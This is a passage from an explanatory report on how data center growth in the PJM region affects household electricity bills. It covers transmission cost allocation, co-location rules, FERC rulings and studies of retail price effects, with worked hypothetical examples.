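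| Local upgrade | A bigger transformer for the surrounding area | Usually the utility | Everyone in the zone |
| Regional line | A 500-kilovolt line across several counties | PJM | Many zones, according to a formula |

PJM charges half the cost of a regional line to all zones in proportion to their peak demand, as the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) describes in a complaint to FERC. It divides the other half using a computer model of power flows, so a zone pays more if more of the line's power goes there. If a line costs $1 billion, a zone with 5% of PJM's peak demand and 10% of the modeled flow owes $25 million for its demand and $50 million for the flow, regardless of who made the line necessary.

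PJM also plans some lower-voltage projects and divides their cost using only the flow model, which often assigns all of it to one zone. For example, customers in ComEd's zone will pay the full $20.8 million for a transformer project at the State Line substation, according to PJM (2026).

These costs reach households in stages. Each utility uses a formula filed with FERC to add up its transmission costs for the year, including maintenance, depreciation, taxes and a return on its investment. The rate depends on how much power customers use when demand in the zone is highest, according to FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025). The companies that supply households pay the rate and pass it on. As with capacity costs, a state commission can divide the total among customers but can't reject it.

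### Dividing a $100 million upgrade

In this hypothetical zone, demand peaks at 9,500 megawatts, and the existing transmission system costs $1 billion a year. A data center then adds 500 megawatts, and the utility builds a $100 million upgrade to serve it.

| | Demand at the peak | If everyone shares the upgrade | If the data center pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 4,000 MW | $40 million | $0 |
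| Other businesses | 5,500 MW | $55 million | $0 |
| Data center | 500 MW | $5 million | $100 million |

If everyone shares the cost of the upgrade, the utility might collect $12 million for it in the first year. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay $3.60 of that.

The household's total transmission bill would still fall, because the data center also pays 5% of the cost of the existing grid. The bill would drop from about $316 a year to about $304 if everyone shares the cost of the upgrade, or to about $300 if the data center pays for it. In this zone, sharing the cost would leave other customers worse off only if the upgrade cost more than about $440 million.

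That result depends on the data center opening. If the developer cancels after the utility has built the upgrade, the household pays about $320, which is $4 more than if nobody had proposed a data center. Minimum demand charges, which many states now impose on large loads, are meant to prevent this.

Even when sharing the cost lowers everyone's bill, households would pay less still if the data center paid for its own equipment. The utility's shareholders would usually earn less, because they get a return on the $100 million only if the utility invests the money itself.

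### Connection costs in seven states

*Connection Costs*, a September 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and science advocacy group, gives the best-known estimate of what customers have paid to connect data centers. Its author, Mike Jacobs, started with the presentations that utilities give PJM's planning committee about their local projects, which do not need PJM's approval. He picked out the projects needed only to connect data centers, followed each one into PJM's regional plan, and checked whether the customer had paid.

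He found 130 such projects in 2024, costing $4.36 billion in total. Virginia had 60 of them, costing almost $2 billion, and Ohio had 37, costing $1.3 billion. The rest were in Pennsylvania, Illinois, West Virginia, Maryland and New Jersey. Utilities reported that the customer was paying for only six of the 130. Jacobs (2025) later put the costs for 2025 at another $3 billion.

The $4.36 billion is what the equipment costs to build, and utilities will add it to bills over several decades. At the 12% rate in the example, customers would pay about $520 million in the first year, and the data centers would pay part of that. E&E News pointed out in *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers* that the $4.36 billion total depends on what utilities chose to report to PJM. Some data centers may have paid part of the cost under private contracts. Jacobs replies in the brief that if they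 did, the utilities did not subtract the money from the costs they collect through transmission rates.

Jacobs's argument is most convincing for equipment that nobody else can use. Many data center connections cost $25 million to $100 million, and they often include transformers on the data center's own property, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills*. The owner of a new power plant has to pay for its connection to the grid, and he wants FERC to apply the same rule to very large customers.

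Utility Dive's report on the brief included no reply from a utility. More generally, utilities have responded to concerns about data center costs by proposing contracts that require data centers to keep paying their bills for 10 to 15 years. Those contracts protect other customers if a data center closes early, but all customers still share the cost of connecting it.

A utility could also point to the savings in the example, where the data center helped pay for the old grid. Whether households see those savings depends on how the utility and its state commission divide the revenue. Jacobs cites Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, which told regulators that revenue from data centers lowers rates only for its largest customers. If households help pay for the connection but get none of the new revenue, their bills go up.

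### The regional plans

PJM's board approved its latest large plan in February 2026, adding $11.84 billion of new projects. In July the board reduced the total by $1.17 billion, mostly by canceling work for New Jersey's offshore wind farms. That left about $69.6 billion in projects approved since 2000, according to PJM (2026). Three plans, approved in late 2023, 2025 and 2026, included more than $22 billion of new projects, equal to almost a third of that total. These figures exclude the local projects that Jacobs counted.

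There is no precise figure for the share due to data centers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel says data center growth is the overwhelming reason for the three plans, and notes that data centers account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand that PJM expects by 2030. Jaffe (2026) reports in *PJM approves $11.8 billion transmission plan to serve growing load* that about 40% of the February plan, or $4.8 billion, will go to Dominion, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers.

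The plan also responds to new power plants in southern Virginia, delays to offshore wind and more power flowing east, according to the American Public Power Association. Data centers are probably responsible for most of the $11.84 billion, but the office's growth figures don't show that they caused nearly all of it.

Customers generally pay what a power line actually costs, including any overrun, unless the builder has agreed to a cap. Constellation's shareholders, by contrast, are likely to pay for an overrun on the reactor uprates. In the February plan, the estimate for the Kellam-Cheriton line rose from $22 million to $43.4 million. NextEra's estimate for a much larger line rose by $404 million, but it had accepted a cost cap.

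Maryland's complaint is about who pays for these lines. PJM has assigned Maryland $2 billion of the $22 billion, although most of the data centers are in other states. The office estimates that an average household there will pay $345 over ten years, or a little under $3 a month. The market monitor estimated that data centers would add about $11 a month to the example household's capacity charges in 2028/29.

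The office's best argument is against the $679 million that PJM assigned to Maryland based on its share of peak demand, because a zone pays that part even if the line is hundreds of miles away. PJM used the model of power flows to assign the other $1.3 billion, so it has at least some evidence that Maryland will use the lines. The office objects that the model relies on speculative forecasts of data center demand and misses some of the technical problems that data centers cause, such as sudden changes in voltage.

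It has asked FERC to charge the zones where the data centers are, and eventually the data centers themselves. PJM filed its answer on July 27, 2026 (PJM, 2026).

Maryland needs FERC's help because its commission can't charge data centers in Virginia. Virginia's commission can make data centers pay more of the transmission costs that PJM assigns to Virginia, but it has no authority over the costs that PJM assigns to Maryland. If the data centers never open, Virginia can protect its households from the cost of the unused lines, but Maryland's households will still pay their share.

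On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM to defend or change its rules for large loads, which it suggested defining as new customers that need at least 50 megawatts (FERC, 2026). PJM must show that it gives states enough information to assign data centers' transmission costs as they choose. Advocates from five states responded that the order failed to address how PJM divides the cost of upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). They have a point, because better information would help Virginia charge its own data centers but wouldn't help Maryland.

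### What changes when a data center sits beside the plant

Some developers have tried to avoid transmission charges through co-location, which means placing a data center beside a power plant so that the data center gets some or all of its power directly from the plant.

In the invented zone, a 500-megawatt data center that joined the grid as an ordinary customer would pay about $50 million a year toward the existing transmission system, which would lower the 3-kilowatt household's bill from $316 a year to $300. If the data center connected directly to a reactor and paid nothing, the household would keep paying $316.

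A co-located data center usually still uses the grid, so it has less reason to object to paying for it. For example, it may need the grid to keep running while the reactor refuels. Even when the reactor is working, the data center's equipment relies on the grid to keep the frequency of the electricity steady.

Co-location also removes supply that other customers were using. If a reactor sends 500 megawatts to a data center next door, PJM loses about 475 megawatts of capacity. But a 500-megawatt data center on the grid would increase the capacity PJM needs by about 470 megawatts, so the shortage grows by almost the same amount either way. FERC made a similar point in its 2025 order, but warned that co-located data centers might arrive faster than the grid could adjust.

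### Amazon and the Susquehanna reactors

In March 2024, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million. The seller, Talen Energy, owns most of the plant and agreed to supply up to 960 megawatts directly from its two reactors. The existing connection agreement allowed 300 megawatts of direct supply. In June, PJM asked FERC to approve an amended agreement that would raise the limit to 480.

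Exelon and American Electric Power, both large utility companies, objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying for it. They estimated that this could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. Talen rejected the estimate, arguing that the data center would not take power from the grid and so should not have to pay transmission charges.

The $140 million comes to about $290,000 a year per megawatt for the 480 megawatts, which seems high for transmission charges alone. It is best understood as what the data center would have paid as an ordinary customer. Pennsylvania households' bills would not necessarily have risen by that amount.

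FERC rejected the amended agreement by two votes to one on November 1, 2024. The majority found that PJM had not shown why the project needed terms that differed from its standard agreement, and did not decide whether the $140 million estimate was correct. Then-chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the decision a setback for reliability and national security. In April 2025, FERC refused to reconsider.

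Two months later, Amazon and Talen replaced the plan. Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, which Talen would deliver over the grid. The local utility, PPL, would provide transmission service, and the companies planned to move the existing direct supply to the grid in the spring of 2026. This made Amazon an ordinary transmission customer, which removed most of the utilities' objection about transmission charges. Grid delivery also let Amazon contract for twice as much power and serve data centers elsewhere in Pennsylvania.

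The change added no supply, since the reactors still produce the same amount of power.

### FERC's rules for co-location

Rejecting one agreement left other developers without clear rules. Constellation, which wanted to host data centers at its own plants, filed a complaint, and FERC opened a wider investigation in February 2025. On December 18, FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable, partly because they were unclear about what co-located customers had to pay.

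FERC told PJM to offer several kinds of transmission service, so that a data center could pay for less of the grid if it agreed to use less. FERC settled many of the charges in a follow-up order on June 18, 2026. Blank Rome's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) summarizes them. The table applies these charges to the 500-megawatt data center, at an invented network rate of $100,000 per megawatt a year.

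| Service | Power it can take from the grid | Yearly transmission charge |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | All 500 MW at any time | $50 million |
| Firm contract for 100 MW | Up to 100 MW at any time | About $10 million |
| Non-firm contract for 100 MW | Up to 100 MW when the grid has room | Less than $10 million |
| No reservation | None | $0 |

FERC also created a temporary service for data centers that want full network service but would otherwise have to wait for upgrades. They can take power when the grid has room and switch to network service automatically once the upgrades are finished.

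A data center with a firm or non-firm contract must install equipment that stops it from taking more than it has reserved. It also pays for some grid services on its full 500 megawatts, including keeping the frequency steady and restarting the system after a blackout. FERC approved a five-year ban on moving from a firm contract to a non-firm one, to stop data centers from switching whenever market conditions change.

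The last row of the table is the most contentious. FERC decided it did not have enough evidence to add a charge for data centers that reserve no power but still depend on the grid to keep their equipment synchronized. Commissioner Judy Chang worried that such data centers could shift transmission costs to other customers, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Chang (2026) wrote that she was ready to act if that happened. Waiting for evidence is reasonable while there are few such data centers, but a new charge will be harder to impose on companies that have already built around the current rules.

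FERC also restricted an older way of avoiding the charges. PJM had let a customer subtract the output of its on-site generator, without limit, from the demand used to calculate its transmission bill. FERC capped the subtraction at 50 megawatts at each location, with exceptions for existing contracts and for some industrial plants that produce heat and electricity together.

Owners of existing power plants must also pay for any grid upgrades needed before they divert power to a data center. If Constellation wanted to move a reactor's output from the grid to a data center next door, PJM would first study what the grid would need without it. Constellation could withdraw the capacity only after it had paid for the upgrades and workers had finished them. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that other PJM customers do not bear those costs.

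This protects other ratepayers from paying for new lines, but it does not replace the lost electricity or bring capacity prices back down. According to FERC's *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (2026), PJM's market monitor complained that the co-location rules did not address the reliability problems caused by moving existing capacity to data centers.

In the same case, Constellation told FERC that a utility had refused to study one of Constellation's co-location designs unless the company gave the utility some of the equipment. Constellation also said that a definition proposed by PJM would let utilities block such projects, and FERC rejected that definition. The dispute helps explain why a company that had fought for co-location might still prefer to sell power to Google and Amazon over the grid.

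### Charges under the 2026 contracts

Constellation says its reactors will stay on the grid, so the co-location charges don't apply to its contracts with Google and Amazon. The data centers should pay for transmission the same way other grid customers do.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Grid upgrades for the reactors' added output | Constellation |
| The existing transmission system | All grid customers, including the data centers |
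| Connecting a new data center | The data center or everyone in its zone, depending on the utility and the state |
| New regional lines | Customers in every zone to which PJM assigns a share |
| Grid upgrades to make up for withdrawing a reactor | Nobody, because the reactors stay connected |

If Google and Amazon ran 4,280 megawatts of data centers in PJM, the amount they have contracted to buy, they would pay about $428 million a year for transmission at the hypothetical rate of $100,000 per megawatt. They would owe this whether they bought their power from Constellation or from a gas plant. For other ratepayers, the main advantage of grid delivery over co-location is that these payments help cover the cost of the existing grid.

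The data centers could lower their bills by using less power from the grid when demand in the zone is highest. If the 500-megawatt data center ran mostly on batteries at those times and drew only 100 megawatts from the grid, it would owe about $10 million a year instead of $50 million. The lower bill would be fair if the drop in demand let the utility build fewer lines. If the utility had already built the lines, other customers would have to pay most of the $40 million difference.

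Who pays for grid connections is harder to assess because Google and Amazon have not said which data centers the contracts are for. Google and other companies pledged in March 2026 to protect consumers from higher prices. A company can keep that promise for a substation on its own site by paying the utility directly. But PJM's formula would still assign Maryland part of the cost of a regional line, even if Google wanted to pay all of it.

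## What studies find about household bills

A data center can raise the price of capacity and still lower its neighbors' bills, if it pays enough toward the wires and power plants they share. Researchers who have tried to measure the net effect disagree about whether bills go up or down. Most used data that end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers in June 2025.

### When a new customer lowers other people's bills

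A utility spends much of its money on things that cost the same however much electricity people use, such as poles, power lines and plants it has already built. A new customer who pays part of these fixed costs leaves less for everyone else to pay. But the utility may also have to buy new equipment or more expensive power. Other customers' bills fall if:

*the new customer's payments > the costs it adds*

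The added costs include any increase in the price of power that other customers were already buying.

In this invented example, a utility's existing customers use 1 million megawatt-hours a year and pay $120 million, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 100,000 megawatt-hours. If supply is tight, its demand raises the market price by $5 per megawatt-hour for everyone.

| | Spare supply | Tight supply |
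|---|---|---|
| Data center pays | $8 million | $8.5 million |
| Cost of serving the data center | $6 million | $6.5 million |
| Extra cost of power for existing customers | $0 | $5 million |
| Existing customers pay in total | $118 million | $123 million |
| Existing customers' price per kilowatt-hour | 11.8 cents | 12.3 cents |

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would save $1.80 a month if there is spare supply and pay $2.70 more if supply is tight.

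A utility's average price across all customers doesn't always show the increase. With tight supply, every existing customer pays more, but the average falls slightly, to 11.95 cents per kilowatt-hour ($131.5 million for 1.1 million megawatt-hours), because the data center pays a lower price than they do. Studies that look only at households avoid this problem.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) expect that new demand has met the condition for lower prices nearly everywhere in the country. In their example, a kilowatt-hour costs about 4 cents on the wholesale market, and building a new gas plant to supply it adds a little less than 4 cents, even after a 60% rise in capital costs. The total is well below the national average retail price of 12 cents.

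But data centers don't usually pay the average price. Industrial customers paid 8.62 cents in 2025, which leaves a much smaller margin, only 0.62 cents, over the 8 cents of added cost. The example also uses a wholesale price from 2014 to 2016, and a slightly higher one would eliminate the margin. Watten and his coauthors acknowledge that in a competitive market, a large increase in demand can raise the earnings of every existing plant whose price isn't fixed by contract.

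### What happened to retail prices

Researchers at the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared electricity use and prices across states from 2019 to 2024 in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues). After adjusting for inflation, prices fell in the states where use grew fastest and generally rose in states where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. The laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle have since added that high data center demand does not appear to change this pattern.

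Developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so the pattern doesn't prove that growth lowers prices. Watten and colleagues therefore looked for something that affects where developers build but doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways. If states with more planned highway have more data centers and lower prices, after adjusting for population and economic output, the researchers attribute the lower prices to the data centers.

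One study, using data from 2015 to 2024, reports that doubling data center capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5%, with a likely range of 1.4% to 12.1%. Its equation is logarithmic, so an exact doubling would lower prices by closer to 2.4%. The study also reports that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6%, but that figure is based on the estimate for 2015 to 2024. The separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large and implies a cut of about 3%.

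The highway method could still give a wrong estimate if states with long highway networks have cheap electricity for other reasons, such as plenty of open land for wind farms. When the same researchers compared each state's prices with its own past prices, without the highway data, they found an effect close to zero. Watten and Blanford work for the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that utilities largely fund.

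By contrast, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that data centers raised household electricity prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Across all customers, the estimated increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, and there was none at cooperatives. The increase was also larger in states with competitive power generation, where higher market prices pass through to customers more directly. The states with the Google and Amazon reactors have competitive generation.

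A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania is the only one of the four to include 2025. It matches 385 new data centers with the prices of 42 utilities and estimates what those prices would have been without them. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the data centers added $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households, about 4% of the total price increase since 2020, and $5.40 for industrial customers, about 15%.

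The table converts each result to dollars for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and pays $156.

| Study | Period | Effect on the monthly bill | Covers prices after June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 2019 to 2024 | Lower where total demand grew | No |
| Watten and colleagues | 2015 to 2024 | About $4 less, from growth since 2019 | No |
| MIT | 2010 to 2024 | About $3 more | No |
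| Harvard and Pennsylvania | 2020 to 2025 | About $1.50 more | Seven months at most |

The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found no discernible increase from data centers owned by the largest technology companies. The increases came from data centers whose owners rent space to other businesses. The result is encouraging for Google and Amazon, but it is an average of past projects and may not apply to larger ones. Nordqvist notes that one of the researchers, Serguei Netessine, was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though the team received no research money from the companies it studied.

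### Why these studies can miss costs in PJM

Capacity prices affect utilities with no data centers as well as those with many. Suppose developers build data centers in one PJM utility's territory, and capacity costs rise by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour both there and at the utility next door. A researcher who compares the two will find the same increase at both and may conclude that the data centers had no effect.

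The highway study has this weakness because it compares states within a region and groups Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Delaware and Washington, DC together, although all of them buy capacity in PJM's auction. The researchers tested whether data centers affect prices in neighboring states, but the highway data predicted data center growth so poorly in that test that the result could not rule out a large increase or a large decrease. The Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate could also be too low if the comparison included utilities that share a market.

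Even researchers who find small national effects treat PJM as an exception. The Washington Post's report on the Harvard and Pennsylvania study, quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), singles out PJM as a place where data centers push some costs onto households. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, explains that past growth was cheap to supply but warns that "the past may not be a prelude", citing PJM as the example. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), also mentions the exception.

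PJM's market monitor attributed $186 of the 3-kilowatt household's capacity costs in 2025/26 to data centers, or $15.50 a month. That is about ten times the national Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate for a whole bill. The monitor counts only capacity and omits any savings from data centers' payments for the existing grid, so $15.50 is probably higher than the net effect in many places. But the national estimate is a poor guide to bills in PJM because it is an average that includes places with no capacity auction and years when capacity was cheap.

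*Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet". That is hard to reconcile with the monitor's estimate unless Tuvel mainly means data centers inside the state. New Jersey is in PJM, so its households also pay a capacity price that reflects data centers in Virginia and Ohio.

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University reached a less favorable result when they studied infrastructure costs, using data on roughly 4,000 data centers, some of them only proposed, and spending on four large US grids between 2020 and 2025. They estimate that data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households paid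 a disproportionate share.

A data center that pays 38% of the cost of new infrastructure could still leave other customers better off, because it also helps pay for the existing grid. In the hypothetical transmission zone described earlier, household bills fell even though the data center paid only 5% of the cost of its $100 million upgrade. The Cornell study covers the first months of PJM's higher capacity prices, but its 38% figure measures who paid for infrastructure, not the change in households' total bills.

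### Virginia's audit

Watten and colleagues found that Virginia's electricity prices rose at about the average US rate through 2024, even though data centers use more than 20% of the state's electricity. In December 2024, the legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of their service, but that growing demand would probably raise other customers' costs.

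Both conclusions can be true because utilities calculate the cost of service by adding up their costs and dividing them among groups of customers according to how much of the system each group uses. Suppose ten customers share $1,000 of costs equally, at $100 each. An eleventh customer joins, and the utility has to spend another $210. Each of the eleven now pays $110. The new customer pays its full share, but that covers only about half of the $210 it added, so the others each pay $10 more.

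Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) expects all customers to share the cost of new power plants. A JLARC analyst explained in Cardinal News (2024) that a large new customer used to reduce what others paid, but when a utility builds a new gas plant, everyone pays for part of it. A rule that makes data centers pay the same average cost as everyone else can't prevent that.

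JLARC projected that a typical household served by Dominion could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation, according to DatacenterDynamics. E3 did the modeling and tested several ways of dividing the costs. E3 reports that electricity demand in Virginia would more than triple if nothing limited the growth of data centers. Utilities may be unable to build enough plants to meet that demand. The projection would then overstate construction costs, but households could face shortages. JLARC finished its work six months before PJM's higher capacity price took effect.

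### Amazon's data centers and utility discounts

E3 later studied individual data centers for Amazon, which funded the work, supplied data and reviewed the analysis before publication. E3 says the conclusions are its own. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared what Amazon's data centers would pay four utilities, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, with what the utilities would spend to serve them. It found that other customers were not subsidizing the data centers "on an individual facility level", and that some facilities brought in more revenue than they cost to serve.

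E3 did the modeling in 2024 and 2025 with projected revenue, so the study does not measure what happened to household bills after capacity prices jumped. It applies the right test to each data center's own service, but it can miss the data center's effect on the price other customers pay. In the hypothetical capacity market described earlier, where 1,400 megawatts of new demand raised the price by $70 per megawatt-day, a single 100-megawatt data center would raise it by $5. Other customers would pay about $260 million more a year, while the data center, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, would pay only about $70 million for all its electricity.

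PJM's price cap prevents that effect for now, and new plants would shrink it over time. But a data center can pay every cost its utility incurs to serve it and still raise other people's bills. Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that "pay your own way" isn't a simple solution.

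Some data centers may not even cover the utility's recorded costs of serving them. Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard Law School describe how a utility can give a large customer a discount and recover the money from its other customers. If serving a data center costs $50 million a year and its contract brings in $45 million, the utility can ask the state commission to approve higher rates for customers who can't switch utilities. Spread over 500,000 households, the $5 million gap would add $10 a year to each household's bills, which few would notice.

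A utility has a reason to shift a data center's costs to other customers because it earns a return on what it builds for the data center. Commissions are supposed to catch such shifts, but the calculations involve many judgments about which customers caused which costs, and utilities know much more about their own spending than anyone else. Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that this complexity helps utilities hide the shift. Latitude Media reported that Peskoe looked across about 40 state proceedings and found that special contracts were approved with little public scrutiny.

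Their paper is a legal analysis published in March 2025, before the higher capacity prices took effect, and it doesn't estimate how much households have paid. It does show why independent access to the kind of data that Amazon gave E3 matters, because outsiders can't apply the test without knowing the contract price and the utility's costs.

### Projections of future bills

Projections generally show larger increases than studies of past prices because they assume much more demand and less spare supply. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, modeled wholesale markets and estimated that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationwide by 2025 and by 15% in Northern Virginia, and that the national increase would reach 12.3% by 2028, according to EconoTimes. About half of the additional money would go to power plants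 that would have run anyway.

A household's bill would rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices, because generation makes up about 58% of an average bill. A 15% increase in wholesale prices would raise the bill by less than 9%, even if suppliers passed on the full increase.

The most detailed projection is for Texas, which is outside PJM and has no capacity auction. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects that would use 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The last column applies its results to a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month.

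| Case | Increase per kilowatt-hour | Increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents | $14.76 |
| New gas plants near the data centers | 0.92 cents | $8.28 |
| Data centers don't share transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $16.83 |

Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase in the main case, and transmission costs cause the rest. Building gas plants near the data centers would save households more than three times as much as making data centers share transmission costs. Developers will probably cancel some of the 371 projects, so the dollar amounts are likely too high, but the comparison between cases is still useful. The comparison also fits estimates from PJM, where the market monitor's estimate for capacity is much larger than Maryland's estimate for new power lines.

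Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, reports Brattle's projections that a large new customer could lower other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%, depending on the circumstances. That would take up to $9 off a $156 bill or add up to $14. According to Roberts, regulators control most of the factors that determine the outcome. In PJM, however, a state regulator has little control over the wholesale price.

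Goldman Sachs expects the AI buildout to raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). This forecast is consistent with the finding that data centers lowered prices through 2024. Watten and his coauthors warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. They add that utilities that build for data centers that never arrive will have to spread the cost over fewer kilowatt-hours.

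### Other reasons bills have risen

Average US household electricity prices rose roughly in line with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the review. In July 2026 the average price was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, up 4.9% from a year earlier.

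The timing suggests a link between data centers and higher bills, but several other costs rose too. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group attribute the increase to a combination of volatile gas prices, grid spending, inflation, storm repairs, wildfire prevention and policy changes. The mix varies a lot from one utility to another.

California's average electricity price rose by nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, while its data centers grew slowly compared with its total demand. Ignoring wildfires could therefore make slow data center growth look like a cause of high prices. Watten and his coauthors checked for this by removing California from their sample and got similar results.

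Repairing storm damage and replacing old poles are mostly fixed costs, so a new data center can reduce each household's share if it helps pay for them. If it pays little toward local poles and wires, as is common, any savings for households must come from its payments for transmission and other shared costs.

The effect of gas prices on bills is harder to separate from the effect of data centers. When data centers push demand beyond what cheaper plants can supply, gas plants set the market price of electricity in more hours, and households become more exposed to any rise in the price of gas. But Watten and his coauthors roughly estimate that data centers accounted for only about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024, so data centers probably had little effect on the price of gas itself.

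## Federal decisions on who must supply and fund new capacity

PJM asked FERC for two new rules in the summer of 2026. One would have let PJM buy new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years and charge the areas where demand is growing. FERC accepted only part of that plan in September. The other would have let PJM cut power to new data centers first in a shortage, unless they had brought new supply. FERC rejected most of it in October. Federal rules still allow a developer to connect a large data center in PJM without adding any capacity.

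PJM cannot simply turn such customers away. Its market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM may refuse service to large loads it can't serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, finding that the monitor had not shown PJM would break any legal requirement without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

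### What PJM proposed for new data centers

Under the first plan, nicknamed "bring your own new capacity", a data center without new capacity could still have connected, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. It would have received a lower class of service, which PJM called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. A data center that brought enough new supply would have had normal service.

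PJM filed the plan on August 13. It covered customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). Power Magazine reported that it applied only to those that started service after June 1, 2027. If a data center brought half the supply it needed, only the other half of its demand would have received the lower class of service.

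In a shortage, PJM would have acted in roughly this order:

1. Tell utilities to cut power to new large loads that had not brought supply. Those with backup generators could switch to them.
2. Call on customers whom it pays to use less when supply is short.
3. Run every available power plant as hard as possible and lower the voltage on the grid.
4. Order utilities to disconnect other customers, including homes.

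Suppose PJM is 3,000 megawatts short on a hot evening, while data centers without their own supply are using 5,000 megawatts. Under the plan, utilities would have cut the data centers' demand by 3,000 megawatts without affecting households. Under the present rules, PJM starts at the second step. If it reaches the fourth step, households have no priority over data centers, even new ones.

The plan would also have affected prices, because PJM would have left these data centers out of the demand it buys capacity for, starting with the auction for 2029/30. In the earlier hypothetical market, where 1,400 megawatts of new data centers raised the price from $200 to $270 per megawatt-day, the price would have stayed at $200. In PJM's real market, the price would have fallen only if the plan had removed more demand than the shortfall.

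The plan also had drawbacks. Most backup generators at data centers burn diesel, so neighbors would have breathed more exhaust on days when the air is often already bad. PJM also proposed that data centers might receive a credit when they cut their use, but it left states and utilities to decide which customers would pay for it. And if PJM bought no capacity for these data centers, investors would have had less reason to build plants for them. The data centers could then have stayed for years on the lower class of service, which was supposed to be interim.

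### Whether Google's uprates would have counted

Google's uprates probably would have counted as new supply, since PJM treats uprates as additions in its fast track for connecting power plants. FERC approved the fast track in June, and it is open to "large new or uprated capacity resources", according to PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). The 2,700 megawatts that Google is buying from existing reactors would almost certainly not have counted.

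If Google had built 3,590 megawatts of new data centers, matching the power it has contracted for, the uprates would have covered about 900 megawatts of them. The other 2,690 megawatts, about three quarters of the total, would have faced power cuts first. Data centers that opened before June 2027 would have been exempt.

If Constellation finishes a fifth of the uprates each year, as assumed earlier, only 178 megawatts would be ready by June 2029. Google would have had to accept the lower class of service for most of its new demand until the early 2030s, or find capacity that could be built faster, such as batteries.

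That would have been a tolerable burden for a company with good backup power, since PJM expects to use emergency measures rarely. It would also have rewarded Google for the uprates, whereas under the present rules Google gets the same service whether or not it pays for new supply.

### FERC's ruling of October 9

FERC rejected the lower class of service and the rules for bringing new capacity in PJM's large load interconnection plan. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

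FERC rejected a PJM plan that would have set the order in which retail customers lose power, based on how they had arranged their supply. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale' — most notably any retail sale", as quoted in *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), SEJ's excerpt from the opening of a report in The Hill. Data centers usually buy electricity at retail, as households do.

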